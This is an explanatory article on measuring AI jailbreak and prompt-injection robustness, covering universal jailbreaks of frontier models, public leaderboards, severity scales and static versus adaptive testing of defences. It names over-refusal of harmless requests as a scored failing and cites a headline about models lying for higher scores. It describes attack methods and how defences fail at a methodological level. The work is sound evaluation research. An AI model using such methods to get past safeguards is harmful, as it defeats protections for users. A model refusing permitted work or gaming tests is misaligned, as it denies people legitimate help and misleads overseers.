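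The universal jailbreak that AISI found in GPT-5.5 also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. This result is more serious than AISI's interim findings on Fable 5, but the two tests don't show which company's safeguards are stronger, because OpenAI supplied the queries for the GPT-5.5 test and AISI had to adapt its methods to longer tasks for Fable 5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which automated attackers try to jailbreak the model over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of withstanding 100 attempts. The test is therefore demanding, but it measures resistance to a persistent attacker rather than whether one strategy works on many requests. OpenAI also ran it without the classifiers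 that protect the product, so the results are not comparable with those of the bounty programmes.

OpenAI says it found universal jailbreaks through intensive automated red-teaming and used them to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards. Companies that search harder tend to find more, so a count of zero means little unless the company also reports how hard it searched.

Disagreements over Fable 5 showed how much can depend on the definition of a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model soon after its release, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

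Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes this as a minor jailbreak because less capable models could do the same things. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock requests that are probably harmless, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. It says that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the method. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak at any point in the episode, so the number of universal jailbreaks found was not enough on its own to determine whether the model was safe enough to sell.

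Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale in which universality is a matter of degree. It scores a jailbreak on four factors: how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak can drop to level 0 over time, as other tools become able to do what it once made possible.

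Anthropic's main claim for Fable 5.1 is that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the highest level on this scale. This is weaker than claiming to have found no universal jailbreak, because an attack could work on every task and still not be critical if only specialists could discover it, and only after months of work.

Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, looked for universal jailbreaks in Fable 5.1 and found none in about 74 hours and 6,500 requests. It reported 11 possible breaks on individual tasks. Anthropic concluded that one was a permitted use and that the other ten were made up of requests its policy allows individually. In four of those ten, the testers got a working exploit with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well on their own. Testers could check this by giving the less capable model the same tasks and the same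 amount of human help, without access to Fable 5.1.

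## How do public leaderboards compare models?

Companies' own red-teaming programmes use different questions, rules and participants, so their results can't be used to rank one company's safeguards against another's. Public leaderboards are meant to fix this by giving every model the same test. Most send prompts to a finished model and grade the replies. For a commercial model, the score reflects the whole system, including refusal training and detectors.

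A good score is not evidence that any particular detector works, because refusal training may have stopped most of the attacks, and outside testers usually can't switch the detector off to check.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

The *AI Security Leaderboard*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in July 2026, compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 attack variants on each model. A variant is a reusable wrapper that can hold any harmful request. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random from known techniques, and one experienced red-teamer wrote the other 500.

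The requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests. Running every variant on all of them would have cost too much, so FAR.AI narrowed the field in three rounds, separately for each model and domain:

1. Try the variant on eight requests, and keep it if it works on at least four.
2. Try it on 24 other requests, and keep it if it works on at least 12.
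3. Run it on all 72 requests, and count it as universal if it reaches the 75% cut-off.

A variant has to pass in only one domain to add to a model's total.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
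| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is too large to be chance. The exact counts mean less, because they depend heavily on who writes the attacks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants worked but only 6.3% of the random ones did. Many variants also share parts, so one fix might block dozens of them.

The expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly or worse in the other four domains. FAR.AI promises to add each major release, but the July results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so they don't show which current model is hardest to jailbreak.

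### How reliable was the grader?

FAR.AI used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to grade whether each reply complied, whether it stayed on the subject, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. A reply had to pass all three tests to count as a jailbreak. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 replies by hand. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

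The missed jailbreaks make the 75% cut-off stricter than it looks. If a variant truly works on a share t of requests, and the grader's errors fall evenly, the measured share is

0.764 × t + 0.023 × (1 − t)

A variant has to truly work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% score needed to count as a universal jailbreak. One that truly worked on 80% would score only about 62%. FAR.AI acknowledges that it may have missed some universal jailbreaks, but argues that this does not change the comparison between models.

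The human check used replies from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and it supports that argument better for the first two. The final labels include no jailbreaks of Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so they can't be used to calculate how many the grader misses on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Reviewers first labelled five GPT-5.5 replies as jailbreaks, all of which the grader had missed, but reversed all five labels after a second look.

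That second review was blind, which is good practice, but it covered only replies on which the grader and the first reviewer disagreed, so it could only improve the grader's figures. Before the second review, the grader's miss rate was 28.5%.

### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold between models. But the figures at the two ends of that range were calculated differently. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That method can't produce a figure for a model with no jailbreaks, because it would require dividing by zero.

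For those models, the *AI Security Leaderboard* imagines an attacker who tries one variant after another and stops at the first success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × variants tried × attempts per variant

The attacker first screens each variant on eight requests, then tests the survivors on about a hundred to check their reliability. FAR.AI also raises the estimated cost when the successful variants are near-copies of each other, because the attacker is then looking for one idea rather than many. If the search finds nothing, FAR.AI uses the highest statistically plausible success rate, which gives a minimum cost.

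That minimum is $14,200 with or without screening first, which is odd because screening should save the attacker a lot of money on a model that resists nearly everything. If almost no variants passed the screen, nearly all would need only eight attempts instead of 103, and the formula would give a minimum of about $1,100.

The comparison is clearer for an attacker who skips the screen. In the four domains where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, a universal jailbreak would cost this attacker $719 to $954 on Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with at least $14,200 on the other two models. That is at least 15 times the cost on Grok, but it could be as little as twice the cost on Gemini in its strongest domain of the four. The true gaps may be far larger, since $14,200 is only a minimum. The models rank in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried.

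The choice of method matters more for comparisons between domains. The launch post lists cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but under the screening-attacker model it is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, at $206. One likely reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies. FAR.AI warns that all the prices assume an attacker who already has its tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

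### What can zero failures show?

Suppose that a share p of all randomly assembled variants are universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5. The chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none of them is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If p is 0.1%, this chance is 37%, so a result of zero would be unsurprising. The chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, which is therefore the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence. For zero failures in n tries, this limit is approximately 3/n.

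FAR.AI estimates that its techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so an upper limit of 0.3% is consistent with as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks. For the expert's 500 variants, the upper limit is about 0.6%, and it applies only to variants that this person might have written.

FAR.AI's leaderboard leaves out methods that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the live model, although FAR.AI considers them particularly effective against the most robust targets. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5, although the UK's AI Security Institute found one for cyberattacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since obtained cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol too. FAR.AI fairly describes its leaderboard as a floor and not a clean bill of health, because failing the test is strong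 evidence of a weak safeguard but passing it rules out only the cheapest attacks.

### The MLCommons benchmark and its secret attacks

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compares each model's replies to plain harmful requests with its replies to the same requests disguised as jailbreaks. The October 2026 release covers eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 264 requests across 11 kinds of harm. Each attack is text-only and uses a single message.

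The main measure is the resilience gap:

gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies to attacks

Across all the models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for attacks, a gap of 7.57 percentage points, but few models had a gap close to that average. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall average weights every model equally, the mean gap for the five larger models must have been about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies to attacks than to plain requests.

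A negative gap could mean that a model is robust, but Maple and colleagues suggest several less favorable explanations, including that the model didn't understand the disguised request or that it refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever the content. A model that does the latter would also refuse harmless requests in the same disguises, so testing it with such requests would separate these explanations.

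The gap alone is also a poor way to choose a model. A model that goes from 1% unsafe replies to 8% has a larger gap than one that goes from 40% to 45%, but it is much safer under attack.

The strength of this design is that it limits how much the grader can distort the result. The same panel of language models judges both sets of replies, and Maple and colleagues calibrated the panel against human labels. They found that language-model judges tend to call safe replies unsafe. If a judge catches a share T of unsafe replies and wrongly flags a share F of safe ones, then

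measured gap = true gap × (T − F)

where the gap is the rise in unsafe replies. Suppose that the true rate rises from 10% to 20%, and that T is 90% and F is 5%. The judge would report a rise from 13.5% to 22%. Both rates are too high, but the gap of 8.5 points is close to the truth.

This works only if the judge makes the same errors on both kinds of reply. An attack can change a reply's style enough to cause grading errors. Maple and colleagues dropped one of their twelve attacks from the results because the judge could not handle it, and the other eleven may have caused similar but smaller problems.

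MLCommons does not disclose which attacks it used, to avoid spreading them and to stop developers from training models on the test. Both are good reasons, given how often detectors have trained on data resembling their own benchmarks. But without the attacks, almost nobody can repeat the experiment, even though anyone can download the eight models. Outsiders found the repeated templates and doubtful labels in older datasets because those datasets were public.

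MLCommons shares its evidence only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and FAR.AI offers an unredacted report to governments, developers and established security researchers. This is a reasonable compromise as long as some of those people publish what they find. Until then, readers have to trust that the hidden attacks are varied and that the test is not accidentally easier for some models than for others.

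Testing only single messages is a more serious limitation than the secrecy. Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco tested 15 closed models with both single messages and longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. The table gives some of the attack success rates, as reported in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

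| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Amazon's model looks far worse than Gemini 3 Pro in the first column and far better in the second. Cisco sells AI security products and uses the results to argue for protection outside the model, but the reversal is still a good reason not to choose a chatbot by single-message scores alone.

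### Why the number of attempts matters

Gray Swan, the company that ran Anthropic's public bounty programme for Fable 5, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 (Gray Swan, 2026). The tracker has 17 benchmarks, including one for indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself, publishes a policy on conflicts of interest and lets others reuse the results. It also sells testing and protection to AI companies, including some that it ranks.

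The news site iAfrica reports how often attackers compromised each model within 15 attacks. The rate was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and slightly higher for Anthropic's models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, had the highest rate, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

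Fakti.bg calls these numbers attack success rates, which readers could easily take to mean the success rate of a single attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An earlier Gray Swan competition reported its results per attempt. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% on 13 models. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The table converts both sets of results using the formula.

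| Result | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, Gemini 4 Argon | 0.16% | 2.3% (reported) | 14% |
| Tracker, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 17% | 94.3% (reported) | Over 99.9% |
| Competition, lowest rate | 0.5% (reported) | 7.2% | 39% |
| Competition, highest rate | 8.5% (reported) | 74% | Over 99.9% |

With the same number of attempts, Gemini 4 Argon ranks as safer than the best model in the competition, even though its reported figure is higher (2.3% versus 0.5%). This comparison is still rough, because the tasks and attacks were different, and competitors also had to keep the user from noticing the hijacking.

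The number of attempts also changes how far apart two models seem. Nemotron's rate is about 110 times Gemini 4 Argon's after one attempt, but about 41 times after 15. After enough attempts, the rate for every model with any weakness would approach 100%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose every attack on a model succeeds in the same 2.3% of test scenarios and fails in the rest. The attack success rate would be 2.3% after either one attempt or a hundred. Publishing the rate after one, 15 and 100 attempts would show whether a model's results are closer to this example or to the formula's estimate.

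The most relevant attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a criminal can send thousands of messages to a company's email assistant, a low rate after 15 attempts should not reassure the company much. The rate after one attempt is more relevant when an attacker has only one chance to edit a web page before the owner notices.

A model's score depends on which attacks are used as well as how many. The US standards agency NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped analyse the competition, reports that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A leaderboard built from attacks that worked on weak models would therefore make robust models look nearly invulnerable.

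### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score from FAR.AI, because all of FAR.AI's requests are harmful. Scale AI's *Fortress* avoids this by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of that crime.

For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains specific usable information. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer is used. The risk score is the average share of "yes" answers, and the over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the tested model refuses. The models below date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are mainly useful for showing how the two measures work together.

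| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Scale AI ranks models by risk but also reports how often they refuse harmless requests, so readers can weigh the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first, although it refuses about one harmless request in five. A public library might well prefer Claude 4 Opus, which has nearly twice the risk score but refuses one in fifty.

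One weakness of the risk score is that a 25 could mean either that a quarter of the replies were fully harmful or that every reply revealed a quarter of the information, and the first would usually be worse. One of the judges, o3, also appears on the leaderboard, although its vote decides a result only when another judge's vote matches it.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

All these leaderboards count failures, but none separates a jailbreak that produces what a search engine would have found from one that gives an attacker a new ability. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released a draft framework for making that distinction. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the framework covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, and the forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

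Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a design close to the scale Anthropic drafted in July. The design scores the same four factors, each from 0 to 3, and combines them into a rating from low to critical. The score for added capability limits how far the other scores can move the rating. The top score for breadth requires only that the jailbreak work on two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, a much lower bar than FAR.AI's 75% of requests.

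The framework measures how much capability a jailbreak adds over a baseline that includes other AI models. If one company's model is easy to jailbreak, a jailbreak of an equally capable rival adds little to what attackers can already do, so it gets a lower rating even though the rival's safeguard is no stronger. The rating is useful for deciding which flaw to fix first, but a run of low ratings is not evidence that a company's safeguard is hard to break. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

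The table compares the four leaderboards. The entry for the tracker covers only its prompt-injection score.

| Leaderboard | What counts as a failure | Attack budget | Does the score measure over-refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard | One attack variant that works on 75% of harmful requests in a domain | 1,000 random and 500 expert variants per model | No |
| MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 | An unsafe reply, compared with the rate for plain requests | 11 reported attacks and 264 requests, one message each | No |
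| Frontier Hazard Tracker | An agent that obeys a planted instruction | 15 attacks | No |
| FORTRESS | Usable harmful information, scored by degree | One message per harmful request | Yes, with paired harmless requests |

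## Do the results hold when attackers adapt?

Suppose a company tests an email assistant by trying 100 known attacks on each of 50 tasks. On each task, two attacks succeed, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 2%. An attacker who can send 100 emails could succeed on any of these tasks by trying every known attack. An attacker who also learned from each failure would probably need far fewer emails.

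The 2% measures how well the assistant copes with a static attack set, a list that someone fixed before the test. A claim that the assistant is secure is a claim about the criminal, who can react to what it does. An adaptive test lets the tester react too. If s(a, t) is 1 when attack a succeeds on task t and 0 when it fails, then for n tasks

static ASR = (1/n) × Σ s(a, tᵢ), with a chosen in advance

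adaptive ASR = (1/n) × Σ max s(a, tᵢ), over every a that the tester tries

As on Gray Swan's tracker, the second figure depends on the number of attempts.

Attackers who adapt pose a different problem from the one that leave-one-dataset-out testing measures. A detector trained on English emails may miss attacks in Portuguese even if the attackers don't know the detector exists, and adding Portuguese examples to the training data may fix that. It would not stop someone who changes the attack each time the detector improves. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, found both problems. Defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others, and an adaptive attack succeeded much more often than static ones against nearly every defence.

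### Seven defences under both kinds of test

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven defences perform against static and adaptive attacks in AgentDojo. It also proposes a rival defence, RETA, which trains the model to check each action against the user's request.

PromptGuard and PIGuard are detectors. DataSentinel and MELON look for signs that a text has changed a model's behaviour. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore planted instructions. The table shows the highest ASR that any of five static or six adaptive attack methods achieved.

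| Defence | Qwen3-4B, static | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 6.4% | 32.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
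| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Averaged over the seven existing defences, the highest ASR rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. The change varied widely between defences. Sandwiching did about as well in both tests, while PIGuard on Llama was the best of the seven against static attacks and the worst against adaptive ones, with the same ASR as no defence.

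However, the static ASRs come from 420 cases, while the adaptive ones come from 40 that He and colleagues selected because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. The strongest adaptive method could also make up to 200 attempts on each case. The highest ASR rose for the undefended models too, so some of the increase is unrelated to the defences. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases, and counting a case as a successful attack if any of them worked, would have made the comparison fairer.

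Case selection does not seem to be the whole explanation, based on the study's other figures. When ASR is averaged over all the methods instead of taken from the highest, the undefended models score nearly the same in both tests (33.3% static and 32.1% adaptive on Qwen, 13.5% and 14.2% on Llama). Yet the mean ASR for the seven defences roughly doubles in the adaptive test, from 12.9% to 23.9% on Qwen and from 6.2% to 12.6% on Llama. The defences therefore seem to lose much of their benefit when the attacker can adapt.

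RETA has the lowest attack success rate under adaptive attack on both models, but its developers ran the tests and set the attackers' budgets. On Qwen, adaptive attacks succeeded in three cases against RETA and ten against MetaSecAlign. RETA also completed fewer of the users' tasks under those attacks, 55.8% compared with MetaSecAlign's 69.2%.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on the same cases, 389 of which came from AgentDojo. Its automated tester was not told which defence it faced and received only the success rate of each attempt as feedback. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate (ASR) against PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0%, and against ProtectAI's detector from 7.2% to 15.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the ASR against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%, so the gap between static and adaptive results depends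 heavily on the agent's model.

Static attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, so the defences had almost nothing to prevent. On every model, agents completed between a quarter and a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard, because it removed harmless text they needed.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks against twelve defences. The attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

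### The May 2025 critique

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that developers had made their defences look better than they were by testing too few types of attack and often leaving out adaptive ones. Some developers relied mainly on a single injected task, an instruction to print a set phrase. A model can learn to ignore that instruction and still obey other injected instructions.

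They also criticised how developers measured usefulness. Two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. Their developers had a language model compare answers from the defended and undefended models with those of an older model. This test can miss a loss of usefulness, because two models can both beat a weak model even when one is much worse than the other. The developers took the similar win rates as evidence that the defences did no harm.

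Jia and colleagues retested both defences on OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark of seven language tasks, and on multiple-choice questions. In the table, a score of 0 means the model never did the attacker's task, and 1 means it always did it correctly. Each cell gives the score for the language tasks first, then the score for the multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Handwritten attack | Automated attack | Automated attack tailored to the defence |
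|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, undefended | 0.52, 0.46 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| With StruQ | 0.03, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.88 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| With SecAlign | 0.06, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.72 | 0.46, 0.88 |

The developers had reported 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign under automated attack. Most of the difference appears before any tailoring, so a wider choice of tasks and a standard automated method were enough to reveal StruQ's weakness. Tailoring the handwritten attack had no consistent effect. The automated results come from only 50 language tasks and 25 multiple-choice questions, so they are good evidence that both defences can fail but only a rough measure of how often.

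The defended models were also less useful. On the language tasks, the undefended model scored 0.65, compared with 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign. In versions built on the base Llama 3 model, each defense lowered the score by only 0.04, so the loss depends partly on which model a developer starts from.

The retest of OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy, which trains a model to give some instructions priority over others, is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini, which was trained this way, scored 0.68 and 0.75 under the handwritten attack. These scores show that the model was vulnerable, but the training may still have helped, because the retest didn't include a version of the model without it.

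Jia and colleagues objected to reporting only AUROC for detectors. Attention Tracker, which tracks how a model's attention shifts between instructions, had an AUROC of 1.00 on both benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks on the multiple-choice questions. Its threshold was badly placed, since an AUROC of 1.00 means that some threshold would have caught essentially every attack without false alarms. When attacks were tailored to the detector, it missed between 66% and 96% of them on the language tasks and all of them on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers report only miss rates for these attacks, so a lower threshold might have caught some of them.

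### Defences that held

Some defences did well under adaptive testing. CaMeL was the most effective in the AutoDojo tests. It plans from the user's request alone and checks where the data in each action came from, rather than trying to recognise attacks, so rewording an attack helps the attacker little. But on four of the five models, it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence did. ROPE, which blocks sensitive actions that rely on untrusted data, kept the ASR at or below 11% for every type of task and reduced task completion in AgentDojo by at most 7 percentage points. Ma and several colleagues also developed ROPE, so they had an interest in it doing well.

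The AutoDojo tester knew only the general kinds of defence in use. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a harder test of defences like CaMeL, in which the attacker knows the exact rules the defence enforces. It describes the outcome as unknown.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked replies before the user saw them. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

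The 3/n rule can't be used to conclude from those 15,000 attacks that the true leak rate is below 0.02%, because it assumes that each attempt is a random draw from the attacks that matter. An automated attacker may make thousands of attempts that are all variations of one bad idea. The filter also had an unusually well-defined job, because the attacker was after known secrets. A filter on replies would not stop an agent from paying the wrong person, for example.

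### Why adaptive results are hard to compare

An adaptive ASR depends on the tester's choices as well as the defence. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran two automated methods against the same small model and measured ASRs of 45.2% and 24.1%. The better method's success also depended on which language model generated its attacks. More capable models did better, but some refused to write attacks because of their safety training. A defence could therefore look stronger only because the tester's model refused to attack it.

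Ma and colleagues found an even larger difference against DataFilter, a language model that removes injected instructions. Their method had an ASR of 33.4%, compared with 5.7% for the best of four earlier methods with the same budget. When they gave two of those earlier methods the larger budgets their developers had used, both did better against nearly every defence. Ma and colleagues' method depended less on its budget. Its ASR against PIGuard rose from 26.0% with two rounds of revision to 30.8% with twelve.

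Results also depend on how much access the attacker has. Jia and colleagues' automated tests needed the model's internal values, which outsiders can't get for a commercial model. An attacker might practise on an open model instead, but Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5. A test with full access can therefore overstate the danger from an outsider, but it is still the right test for a defence whose code and model are public. More access doesn't always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues told their tester why each attempt had failed and showed it PIGuard's scores, the tester's ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. It concentrated on getting past the detector and became worse at influencing the agent.

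Real attackers may also get fewer attempts than testers do, because a company can block an account after several suspicious messages and few of these tests include such blocking. But an attacker who can buy the same product can practise on a private copy without anyone noticing.

A failed attack is hard to interpret. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) present a way of training agents to ignore injections, which cut the static ASR on one model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They also tried an adaptive attack, but in most set-ups it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They wrote that a failed run is not evidence of robustness, and limited their claim to static attacks. Running the same attack on the undefended model is a useful check, because if it fails there too, the test shows nothing about the defence.

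Adaptive tests are also difficult to reproduce. Ma and colleagues argue that tests that rely on human attackers can't be repeated or scaled up, and the bounty programmes for universal jailbreaks share this drawback. FAR.AI's leaderboard avoids the problem by leaving adaptive methods out. Publishing the attacks from an adaptive test lets others check the result, but the attacks then become another static set that developers can train on. When He and colleagues trained on attacks from one adaptive method, a different adaptive method still succeeded on 40.0% of cases, down from 57.5%.

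### What a useful report of an adaptive test states

The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* specifies the targets, the attacker's knowledge and the measures, including how much useful work the system still does. It also defines in advance what a good or bad result would mean, which makes a bad one harder to explain away.

*GreyZone* (2026), which examines attacks on complete applications, adds that a report should define success precisely and include a record of what the system did. In one of its cases, an automated tester used the application's responses to refine its request. This should not count as a successful attack, because the application never disclosed the password or key the tester was trying to get.

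An imaginary report on an email assistant could give most of what a reader needs in a few sentences:

> We tested version 3 of the detector at a threshold that flags 1% of our customers' harmless emails. Two outside testers knew how the detector works but saw only the assistant's replies. They had 40 hours and up to 200 attempts on each of 100 tasks, and we counted a success only when the logs showed that the assistant had sent the protected file. They succeeded on 12 tasks with the detector and 45 without it. Known attacks, given the same number of attempts, succeeded on 3 tasks with the detector and 30 without it. The assistant completed 91% of ordinary tasks with the detector and 94% without it.

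The detector stopped 27 of the 30 known attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (90%), but only 33 of 45 (about three-quarters) when testers could adapt. Testing only known attacks would therefore have overstated its protection against adaptive attackers. Even 200 attempts may be too few to represent a more persistent attacker, and another team could repeat the test with more.
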